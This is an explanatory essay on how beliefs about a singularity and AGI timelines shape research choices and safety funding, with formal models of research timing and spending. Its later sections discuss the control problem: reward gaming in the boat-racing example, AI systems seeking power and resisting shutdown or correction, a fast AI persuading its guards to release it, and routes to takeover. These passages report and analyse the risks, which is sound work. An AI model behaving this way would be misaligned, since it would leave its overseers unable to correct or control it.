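# How beliefs about a technological singularity affect AGI research methods and priorities

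## What the singularity is and how belief in it could change research

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technological change, usually driven by artificial intelligence (AI), becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict or steer. The idea goes back to the 1950s. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) observed that most discussion of it had taken place outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops organised by the independent Singularity Institute. By 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were publicly saying that the singularity was near or had begun, while other researchers dismissed the claim. People on both sides choose research methods, award grants and run laboratories, so their expectations could affect research well before anyone knows who is right.

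### Three versions of the idea

The statistician I. J. Good sketched the version of the singularity now known as the intelligence explosion in a 1959 report that Stafforini excerpts, and returned to it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, these could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

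Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", which needs only faster hardware. Suppose processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and human-level machines take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would occur within four years. Physics rules out infinite speed, but the physical limit may still be far above human capacity.

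In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) emphasized the limits of what people can know. He wrote that once something more intelligent than people drives progress, "our models must be discarded". AI was one of four routes he described to greater-than-human intelligence, along with computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

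In *The Six Epochs*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) argued that the pace of technological change doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He thought most forecasters miss this because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He dated the singularity to about 2045. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the date comes mainly from hardware: all living human brains together perform around 10²⁶ computations per second, and by the mid-2040s each year's new computers would perform a billion times as many. AI Impacts finds no clear reason why the threshold should be a billionfold excess rather than rough parity, which Kurzweil expected in the early 2030s.

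Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, pointed out that these three ideas support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Extending a hardware curve to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts Vinge, who held that nobody can predict what follows that arrival. It also contradicts Good, because progress would outpace the old curve during an intelligence explosion.

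People still use the term inconsistently in 2026. In July Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) dispute this in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. In December Altman put humanity "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, and spoke of full recursive self-improvement as a button still to push. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in October of the singularity's "early stages" in *Import AI 477* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speaks of its "foothills", as quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). All three work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Outside these labs, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts in *Sorry, Sam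 and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that any single moment will mark the singularity, since intelligence has many dimensions and AI has advanced further on some than on others. Because there is no agreed threshold, saying only that the singularity has begun reveals little about what the speaker expects next.

### Whether, when and how fast

It is easier to connect research decisions with three narrower beliefs, about whether a singularity can happen, when it would happen, and how fast it would unfold. Chalmers's version of the argument separates them. Chalmers argues that AI of at least human level will arrive "before long", that AI more intelligent than any person will follow "soon after", and that AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse will come soon after that. Chalmers allows "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to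 mean within decades, and assumes that no war, other disaster or deliberate halt intervenes. In 2010 Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but still thought the argument deserved serious attention.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. AGI has no agreed threshold. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI already existed, while recent research papers concluded that it did not, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. A person's timelines are their probability distribution over when AGI, or another stated level of AI, will arrive. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far above it.

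How strong a claim someone makes about the speed of AI progress depends on the growth curve they assume. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty. Most models of an intelligence explosion assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. In one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad notes that a well-known 1960 model of world population used the same kind of curve and projected an infinite number of people by 2026. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and objects only to the growth that is supposed to follow.

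Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson agreed in a debate that machine intelligence was coming and would matter a great deal, but they disagreed about how it would develop. Yudkowsky favoured scenarios in which one harmless-looking machine in a basement grows over a weekend until it can take over the world. Hanson expected a more gradual speeding-up across society as a whole. In *When Is "Soon"?*, Hanson argues that the difference matters for policy, because the ways generations already manage their conflicts may still work if each generation of minds is roughly as powerful as the next, but look insufficient against the machine in the basement. Someone can also expect an intelligence explosion without expecting a fast takeoff. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, the researcher Paul Christiano considers an explosion "very likely" but predicts a slow takeoff.

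Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing largely about the control problem, which is how to ensure that AI systems more capable than people keep doing what people want. Alignment research is the technical work on giving AI systems the goals and behaviour their makers intend. In his 1959 report, Good had already written that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". His 1965 paper called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need make, but only if it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge quotes that condition but doubted that anyone could enforce it. He argued that a mind that thought a million times faster than its guards would find a way to get itself released through the advice it gave them, and that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine weaker than its unrestricted rivals.

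### Transformationalists and skeptics

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) offer an explanation for why people with much the same technical knowledge disagree about this. They divide the field into "transformationalists", who largely take it for granted that AI development could soon achieve AGI and remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Transformationalists include both people who expect extinction and people who expect abundance. Transformationalism and skepticism each have a strong and a weak variant.

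| | Strong variant | Weak variant |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman) | It is likely, provided that present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible (Bostrom) |
| Skeptics | Nobody can usefully forecast technology so far ahead (the philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu) | Long-range forecasts are possible, but the transformationalists use the wrong rate or the wrong model (the forecaster Theodore Modis) |

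Fisher and Severini argue that the camps disagree more about the history of technology than about technical facts. They trace the disagreement to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether people could recognise it there; how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict; and whether innovation will outpace the obstacles to it, keep up with them or fall behind. They hold that science cannot prove an answer to any of these. Their best example is the long dispute between Kurzweil and Modis. Modis supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's book, but thinks the same data show the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Kurzweil replies that they differ only over how long the levelling-off will take. Modis's method has also failed at times. An S-curve fitted in the early 2000s predicted that internet use would level off at about 72 percent, but the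 American figure is now near 92.

The thesis fits the first two questions better than the third. Economists measure whether new ideas are becoming harder to find, and Fisher and Severini themselves cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Thorstad cites related figures for computer chips, which improved steadily from 1971 to 2014 even though output per unit of research effort fell eighteenfold. Evidence also leads people towards belief in a singularity. Clark's talk of a singularity under way is based on AI "beginning to operate at the frontier of human science", which is an observation about machines and doesn't depend on a theory of history. It seems safer to conclude that technical facts constrain the disagreement without settling it, so researchers who read the same papers can still plan for different futures.

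### How belief could reach research

Belief could affect research by at least six routes: choice of method, choice of problem, money, recruitment, secrecy and speed.

Someone who expects machines to design their successors has a reason to prefer whichever method will lead soonest to automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do the work of AI researchers and engineers. One candidate method is scaling, which improves AI mainly by training larger models with more data and computing power. Research priorities also depend on the kind of intelligence explosion expected. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three: one that needs only better software, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. A laboratory that expected the software-only version would have less reason to wait for new factories.

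Vinge provides an early example of how belief in a singularity can affect which problems researchers choose. He argued that people and computers might reach superhuman intelligence together, and he listed projects that "take on special significance" from that point of view, including mixed human and computer teams at chess tournaments and decision-support systems that users could guide as well as consult. How soon researchers expect a singularity also affects their choice. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, may seem worth pursuing to a researcher who expects to have twenty years but not to one who expects to have three.

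Belief in a singularity can influence research through funding, even when the researchers do not share the belief. Thorstad credits the singularity hypothesis with contributing to a shift in giving within effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it does the most good. Some donors moved from global health and development towards preventing catastrophe from self-improving AI. Belief can also affect who does the research, because a laboratory that announces superintelligence as its goal will tend to attract applicants who find the goal plausible and put off those who find it silly. Finally, a researcher who thinks that the first group to reach AGI will gain a lasting lead, or that the method would be dangerous in the wrong hands, has a reason to withhold results that other scientists would publish.

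Belief in a singularity could speed up AGI research or slow it down. Good begins his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge thought the competitive advantage of automation was so great that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. Fisher and Severini add that such beliefs can help to fulfil themselves. If AGI does become inevitable, they argue, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors were convinced that it was. Yet Altman, who also firmly expects a singularity, argued in December 2026 for limits on how fast and how far AI self-improvement may go.

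### Cause, justification or common origin

When a researcher who expects a singularity makes a choice that fits that expectation, the belief may have caused the choice. The researcher may also have adopted the belief later, to justify something they already wanted to do for profit, prestige or curiosity. Or the belief and the choice may share a cause, such as the researcher's employer or training.

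Kurzweil's work led to belief in the singularity at least as much as it followed from that belief. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil recalls studying technology trends because most inventions fail through bad timing. The resulting models guided Kurzweil's choice of projects, and the interest then "took on a life of its own" and grew into long-range forecasts. Kurzweil suspected that other scientists' work also shaped their forecasts, and complained that many speakers at a 2003 conference on the next fifty years had merely reflected the research priorities of the day. Good's paper raises a different doubt. It predicts that the first ultraintelligent machine will probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but it presents this prediction alongside a theory of how the brain works, and a reader could accept the prediction without believing in an intelligence explosion.

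Accusations of after-the-fact justification are common and hard to check. Fisher and Severini quote Marc Andreessen, who claimed that some of the people warning about AI are company heads hoping for regulation that would shut out competitors. Andreessen also has a stake, since he invests in AI.

Beliefs about the singularity and choices about research probably often share causes. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, again in Fisher and Severini's account, attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and described himself as "mildly depressed". Kurzweil blamed "scientist's pessimism", the caution that scientists learn in training. Fisher and Severini observe that the firmest skeptics often come from mainstream academia, where long-range speculation has little standing. An academic who doubts the singularity and works on near-term problems may do both because the discipline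 rewards both. Surveys can have a similar bias, because people who take AGI seriously are more likely to answer questions about it. In the polls behind Bostrom's forecasts, about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run.

Some kinds of evidence can help show whether a belief about the singularity influenced a researcher's decision. A belief recorded before the decision could have caused it, but one that first appears afterwards may be a justification. Self-interest is a less likely explanation when the researcher lost money or standing by the decision. Comparing researchers who have the same employer and training but different expectations rules out some common causes of both belief and decision. An experiment that changed people's expectations and then tracked what they chose to work on would rule out more.

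## Models of how expected timing should change research and spending

Several writers have modelled how expectations about when AGI will arrive should affect which projects people choose and how fast they spend money. Their models start from a date or a spread of possible dates, plus guesses about things like how hard the problem is and how fast money grows, and calculate which choice would best serve a stated goal if the guesses were right. The results show what differences in behaviour to look for between people with different timelines, and sometimes there should be none. They don't show whether any researcher or funder actually chooses that way. Nearly all of this work is about reducing the risks of AI, and very little is about how to build it.

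### When work is worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) asked whether an hour of work is worth more early or late. Existential risks threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Ord's main reason for waiting is that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. He calls this nearsightedness. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. It may then turn out that AI was not the most serious risk, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. That person could have achieved more by starting later, with better information.

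Four other considerations favour acting early. Course setting means finding out which direction to go in. A movement that is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists loses less if it discovers this in its second year than in its tenth. Self-improvement means making lasting gains in ability, such as by earning a university degree, which is more useful at the start of a career than near the end. Growth means using work now to produce more workers or money later. Ord thought that an extra hour spent early on recruiting people to a cause could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Serial depth matters when tasks have to happen in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. If a research problem has many such stages, adding people at the end will not make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business involved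 lead times of a couple of years at most.

Ord guessed that research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He therefore advised people to concentrate on direction, skills and recruitment for the next decade and to leave more of the specialist research until later. He still saw a case for some early technical research, because it might show whether a risk was credible or win the subject academic respect, and because a movement that stayed abstract for too long would struggle to survive.

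This advice depended on the forecasts of the time. In a survey of 174 experts that Ord cites, the median date for a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Someone who expects AGI in three years has much less reason to follow the advice. The dangerous systems would probably resemble those already in use, so nearsightedness would be a smaller problem, and new recruits would have little time to recruit anyone else. On Ord's reasoning, people who come to expect AGI sooner should generally shift from building up the field to direct technical work.

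### A threshold between quick and slow projects

A made-up example gives a rough idea of how much two people's timelines must differ before they should choose different projects. A researcher can take on a quick project or a slow one. The quick project always produces value *a*. The slow one produces a larger value, *b*, but only if it is finished before AGI arrives. If AGI arrives first with probability *p*, the slow project has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*b*, so it is the better choice when *p* is below 1 − *a*/*b*.

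Suppose the slow project is worth four times as much as the quick one, so that *b* = 4*a* and the threshold is 75 percent. The slow project's expected value is 3.2*a* for a researcher who puts *p* at 20 percent and 2*a* for one who puts it at 50 percent, so both should choose it. For a third researcher, who puts *p* at 80 percent, it is only 0.8*a*, so that researcher should choose the quick project. The second researcher's estimate is 30 percentage points from each of the others, but only the gap with the third crosses the threshold and changes the choice.

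The answer also depends on how much of the slow project's value survives the arrival of AGI. If a quarter survived, the slow project would be worth at least *a* in every case, and the quick project would not be the better choice under any belief about timing.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) later applied similar reasoning to the decision whether to write another book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, counting the time needed to plan, sell, write and publish it, and puts the chance of transformative AI within that period at about one in five. By transformative AI he means, loosely, AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A new book would therefore keep about 80 percent of the value it would have had without a deadline. It is still the better choice if, without a deadline,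 it would be more than 1.25 times as valuable as a quick alternative. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, Ord thought there was no time to write another. He now believes he gave that argument too much weight.

Observers who ignore such thresholds can easily misread what researchers do. Two researchers with quite different timelines may both follow their beliefs and still do the same work, while two who agree about the date may do different work because one has a more promising long project.

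### How fast to spend

Funders have to decide how much to spend now and how much to invest so that they can spend more later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this decision for a single funder who controls all the money that the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk and aims only to maximise the probability that AGI goes well. The calculation below uses Cook's best guesses.

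1. The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows at 20 percent a year at first and later at 8.5 percent. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over how AGI is developed, and invests the rest.
2. Spending adds to a stock of research, *R*, and a stock of influence, *I*. If the funder spends *x* a year on research, *R* changes at the rate *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*. The exponent means that doubling the spending buys only 1.23 times as much new research. The second term means that about 3 percent of existing research goes out of date each year. Influence loses half its value in under three years. It also becomes more expensive as competitors arrive: Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60 percent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy only 2 percent as much.
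3. Research and influence together determine preparedness, *S* = (0.6*R*^0.3 + 0.4*I*^0.3)^(1/0.3). Each can partly replace the other, but a funder with plenty of one and none of the other is poorly prepared.
4. The probability of success if AGI arrives at time *t* is *Q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀))). This is an S-shaped curve, where *l* sets the steepness and *S*₀ the midpoint. Extra preparedness helps little at the bottom of the curve, a great deal in the middle and little again near the top.
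5. Nobody knows the arrival date, so the model averages over all of them: *U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) *p*(*t*) e^(−0.02*t*) d*t*. Here *p*(*t*) represents the funder's timelines. The last factor reduces the weight of later success by about 2 percent a year, mainly because another catastrophe might come first.

The last step averages the chance of success over the dates when AGI might arrive, weighted by how likely each date is. Without the 2 percent discount, if AGI is equally likely to arrive on two dates, and the chance of success is 20 percent on the first and 40 percent on the second, the overall chance is 30 percent. A computer program searches for the spending schedule that maximizes this average.

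Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three median arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25 percent in the easy case, 10 percent in the medium and 4 percent in the hard. The table gives the optimal percentage of the funder's capital to spend per year, averaged over 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
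|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The ranges in the bottom row reflect inconsistencies in Cook and Corlouer's account. For the hard case, they give both 8 and 6 percent with a 2040 median, and 5, 6.5 and 9 percent with a 2050 median. Depending on which figures are used, the optimal rate could fall from 8 to 5 percent or rise from 6 to 9 percent as the median moves from 2040 to 2050. All of these rates are far below the 35 percent for 2030.

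If a funder spends 35 percent a year, a fund growing at 20 percent a year would halve in less than five years. Spending this fast makes sense if AGI will probably arrive soon, because money left over afterwards does nothing for the funder's goal. With a later date, a funder who faces a hard problem has time to let the money grow and then pay for enough work to reach the steep part of the curve. Greater difficulty therefore raises the optimal spending rate when the median arrival date is 2030 but lowers it when the median is 2040 or 2050.

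Cook and Corlouer compared the optimal spending schedules with steady spending of 4 percent a year. In the medium case with a 2030 median, the optimal schedule increased the discounted chance of success by at least 39 percent in relative terms. In the hard case with a 2050 median, the increase was about 1.6 percent, so uncertainty about the exact spending rate matters little in practice there.

### Why the models disagree

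Michael Dickens, who writes about philanthropy, had built a simpler model in which the optimal spending rate never exceeds 5 percent a year. A funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. If the funder has paid for enough research when AGI arrives, humanity survives and the funder can use the remaining money for other good purposes; otherwise, everyone dies. Both the arrival date and the amount of research needed are uncertain. If the median arrival date is ten years away, the best rate is 5 percent a year for the first decade. If it is about thirty years away, the best rate peaks at around 3 percent a year, and if it is a hundred years away, the best rate is zero for the first fifty years.

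In both models, the funder should spend faster when timelines are shorter. The recommended rates differ largely because the funders have different goals. Dickens's funder values money left over after AGI arrives, and Cook and Corlouer's does not. An earlier version of Dickens's model, which also ignored leftover money, produced much higher rates, and under some conditions the funder spent everything at once. Dickens also assumed that money can buy any amount of research immediately, so waiting has little downside beyond the risk that AGI comes first. In Cook and Corlouer's model, waiting has a further downside because influence becomes more expensive.

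The results also depend on whether a model covers money or people. Dickens reran the model with a workforce that could grow by 20 percent a year through recruitment and training, starting from 1 percent of the capacity it was likely to need. With a median AGI date of 2050, the best plan was to spend all effort on building capacity until 2050 and then begin direct research. Cook and Corlouer found a milder version of this result in a second model, where the funder's resources include skills, people and trust as well as money. With a median of 2040 or 2050, the community should use up no more than about 3 percent of these resources a year on work of immediate but short-lived value. With a median of 2030, it should use 5 to 10 percent. Both results support Ord's 2014 advice to put growth first when AGI is far away.

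Uncertainty about the inputs also lowers the optimal rates. The main model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook reports spending at least five minutes on each estimate, but sometimes no more. In a later simulation, Cook drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges, and the fixed rate that did best overall was 4 to 6 percent a year, close to Dickens's figures and far below 35 percent. Some of the original inputs also became outdated. The estimate of how fast the community's money was growing relied on a total of $32.3 billion, which included Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the month after Cook and Corlouer published. In their model, slower growth or a smaller starting fund lowers the optimal rate.

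Cook then used the model to estimate how much a funder gains from having accurate timelines. The calculation compares a short forecast, with a median of 2027, and a medium one, with a median of 2039. It assumes that a funder who is almost certain of one forecast becomes almost certain of the other and changes the spending schedule to match. Cook's summary gives a gain of 40 percent for moving from medium to short timelines and 20 percent for moving the other way. In the worked example, the larger gain comes from moving from short to medium. That move raises the discounted chance of success from 0.127 to 0.172, a gain of 35 percent, while moving from medium to short raises it from 0.178 to 0.213, a gain of 20 percent. The example is probably the better guide, because it agrees with Cook's discussion of the results and because a funder who wrongly expects AGI soon spends money early that could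 have grown.

Cook found little or no gain when a funder's confidence in one forecast changed by less than 10 percentage points, and very little even when it moved from 40 to 60 percent. As in the threshold example, moderate disagreements about dates should often barely change behaviour. The models predict large differences mainly between people confident of an early date and people confident of a late one.

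None of these spending models includes an intelligence explosion. AGI arrives in a single event, and Cook and Corlouer treat progress in AI and in safety research as independent, although they acknowledge that AI assistants may speed up safety work. Takeoff speed enters only through an optional "fire alarm", a final period in which the funder knows AGI is close and can spend some of the remaining money. An alarm that let the funder spend 10 percent of that money over six months raised the value of the outcome by 36 percent. The economist Phil Trammell pointed out an error in this part of the model. Cook called the implementation "subtly problematic" and had not recalculated the results. The nine cases in the table leave out the alarm, but the simulation that produced the 4 to 6 percent range includes it.

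Trammell also questioned the assumption of a single funder. Real funders control only part of the money and must consider how others will respond, which turns the calculation into a game that quickly becomes too complicated to solve. Outside research causes a related problem, which Cook and Corlouer expect is their model's biggest weakness. If academics and companies do most of the necessary work anyway, the funder's schedule makes little difference.

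A funder's spending rate is weak evidence of its timelines. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3 percent of its capital a year on AI risk, below the optimal rate in every case in their table. The funders may have expected AGI later than 2050, or valued leftover money, as the funder in Dickens's model does. They may also have wanted to spend more but lacked good projects, which Cook and Corlouer consider plausible.

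### Planning for a wide range of dates

By 2026 Ord thought too many people were planning for a single date. He argues that informed experts disagree so much about timelines that nobody should be confident of a narrow range. His own median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years away. Even people known for short timelines are less certain than they may seem. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028 and his median is 2030, but he gives a 10 percent chance to dates more than about 25 years away. Ord divides this forecast by US presidential term: 28 percent for the current term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after that and 24 percent for all later terms. A plan for only the most likely term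 would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

Ord's first recommendation is to hedge against early arrival. The world would be least prepared then, so early dates deserve somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. People who already work on AI risk may instead be betting on an early date when they mean only to hedge against one.

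Second, Ord recommends keeping some projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field, doing foundational research or completing a PhD. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord did not know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. He also advises people who take later dates seriously to be less enthusiastic about approaches that depend on details of today's world, because the core technology of AI and the leading companies may both have changed by 2035.

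In 2014, Ord expected specific research to be worth much more if people did it later. He now argues that work on AI safety and governance has extra value today because few people do it, which in some cases matters more than whether the work will be finished in time.

In a forum discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one reader argued that most people should still concentrate on early dates. The reader put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within five years at 50 percent. At those odds, the threshold calculation still favors a five-year project if it is worth more than twice the quick alternative, so the reader's argument depends partly on what the projects are worth. The reader thinks work aimed at early dates has more influence because it is easier to fit to a world that has changed less, and because the danger is greater if AGI comes soon. The reader also expects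 such work to remain useful if AGI comes late, but thinks work aimed at late dates is less useful if AGI comes early. If that is right, Ord's long projects need a larger advantage than his book example suggests.

Another reader doubted that people who work on AI risk are hedging well. The reader said that many of them study problems other than alignment without asking how anyone would solve those problems if little time remained. The reader also thought that too few people were trying to delay AGI.

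In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord accepted that short-term work is more concrete and more neglected, but he rejected the advice that everyone should choose projects that produce results within a year or two. He proposed that people specialise in different possible dates for AGI so that the community as a whole covers the range. His example was a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless to start if AGI is two years away but could be the most important project of all if it is ten years away. Someone who specialises in such a project may have the same timelines as a colleague preparing for next year, so observers cannot infer a researcher's timelines from their choice of project alone.

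### Leaving problems for later AI

The models above mostly treat AGI as a deadline. People who expect an intelligence explosion may also see it as a source of help, and so have a reason to postpone some work. In its most extreme form, the argument is that only alignment matters now, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would take over and make other preparations useless, while one with the right goals could solve the remaining problems better than people could. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) accepts this argument for some problems and rejects it for others.

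They agree that it makes little sense to put much more effort into searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon make the search dramatically faster, because the extra work would help only until the AI arrived. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, since both will probably come late in the explosion, but they still want a few people to develop expertise in these areas.

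Other problems will arise before AI can solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a group of people could use moderately advanced AI to seize a country or an AI company before AI could take power by itself. It is easier for AI to help people who already have power than to act alone. Once such a group controlled the superintelligence that came later, nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

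Some opportunities also disappear early. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant space treaty has lasted almost 60 years with little change. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to share power if they get there first, because a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources is worth more to them than a 20 percent chance of everything. This assumes that a government values the first fifth of those resources more than each later fifth. The winner might also break the promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that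 making such promises credible would be very hard.

People can also work now to make later AI more useful. Researchers could collect specialised data and define clear questions so that AI can help with a particular problem a few months sooner. During an intelligence explosion, AI could do an enormous amount of additional work in those months. Governments could change the rules that keep officials from using the best models. Developers could decide how an AI adviser should respond to a politician who wants help only with gaining personal advantage. Researchers who expect an intelligence explosion might therefore shift from work that AI will soon do better to preparing AI to do that work.

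MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an intelligence explosion this century above 50 percent, and think it could quite plausibly start in the next ten years. Much of their advice does not depend on that estimate, because they expect many of the preparations to cost little if the explosion never comes. However, they give no calculation comparing the costs with the benefits, and some of their proposals would be expensive, such as gaining a large enough lead over rival countries to allow a pause.

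They favour slowing an intelligence explosion, for instance through mandatory testing before release, but they also suggest that faster progress on algorithms now could make it less abrupt. Researchers would already have made some of the possible software improvements, so AI systems that improved their own software would run short of computing power sooner. A laboratory that expects an intelligence explosion could therefore give a safety reason for speeding up its research, but so could one that had already decided to speed up for commercial reasons.

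## Whether the case for work on the control problem depends on a singularity

The models of timing and spending assume that AGI could go badly and that work on the control problem would help. Some people accept or reject these assumptions based on whether they expect an intelligence explosion. A researcher's interest in control should depend heavily on whether they believe in the singularity if the danger comes entirely from an explosion, but believers and doubters should share many priorities if capable AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous without one.

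### From self-improvement to control

The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two arguments that often appear together. One is that AI systems may seek power in pursuit of their goals. The other is that AI will improve very quickly once it can contribute to AI research. Combined, they lead from self-improvement to an urgent need for work on control:

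1. People will build AI systems that can do AI research. An explosion requires this, but AI could be dangerous without it.
2. These systems will improve AI so fast that it soon far exceeds human ability. This is the intelligence explosion itself.
3. Some of the resulting systems will pursue goals that their makers did not intend. This requires capable AI with goals, but no explosion.
4. Those systems will seek power and resist correction, because both help with almost any goal. This doesn't require an explosion either.
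5. They will be able to overpower people. An explosion makes this much easier to believe, though there are other ways it could happen.
6. People will have little time to notice and correct mistakes. This usually rests on an explosion.
7. Researchers must therefore solve the control problem beforehand. This follows only if early research will still apply to the systems that eventually arrive.

The evidence for unintended goals comes from ordinary AI systems. Bales and colleagues describe one whose designers wanted it to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded it for scoring points, so it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning. Another system learned to collect apples in a game while fending off monsters, which meant picking up shields. When researchers removed the monsters, it kept collecting shields, a habit that made sense only under its training conditions. Neither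 system was close to human level, so failures like these don't depend on self-improvement.

The example of the circling boats does not by itself show that AI would struggle for power. That takes a further argument. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for most goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, points out that a machine could resist being switched off simply because it would then fail to achieve its objective, even if it had no wish to live. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, likewise concludes that the risks of AI come from indifference rather than malevolence. One objection, which Bales and colleagues take seriously, is that only the goals of real future systems matter, and that human intentions and training methods will constrain those goals. Another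 is that people could build advanced AI that has no goals of its own. Bales and colleagues regard both debates as unsettled.

Superintelligence would be the most obvious way for AI to overpower people, but Bales and colleagues mention two others. Software is easy to copy, so very many AI systems could cooperate. People might also hand over power willingly, for example by letting AI control military drones.

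Thorstad welcomes arguments that don't depend on a singularity but thinks their proponents have more to prove. If powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals have time to compete with it and people have time to react, so it is less clear that any one system could take control of the world. If AI has only ordinary abilities, such as hacking and making money, proponents have to show how those abilities could destroy humanity or permanently limit its future. Thorstad notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that. If the danger is further away, it is also less obvious why anyone should work on it today.

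These are fair demands to make of an argument about human extinction. But much control research needs only a weaker premise. A government that only expects AI systems to run power stations or trade on stock markets has reason to want systems that don't pursue the wrong goals, even if the worst outcome would be a serious accident. The prospect of an intelligence explosion therefore affects how bad and urgent the problem looks more than whether there is a problem.

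### Whether AGI is too far away to work on

The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell replies that when to start work depends on how long a solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, people wouldn't wait until 2068 to start work, because they couldn't know in advance how long it would take. Russell also thinks the Mars comparison is misleading because hardly anyone is trying to move billions of people there, while companies and governments are spending heavily on more capable AI. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

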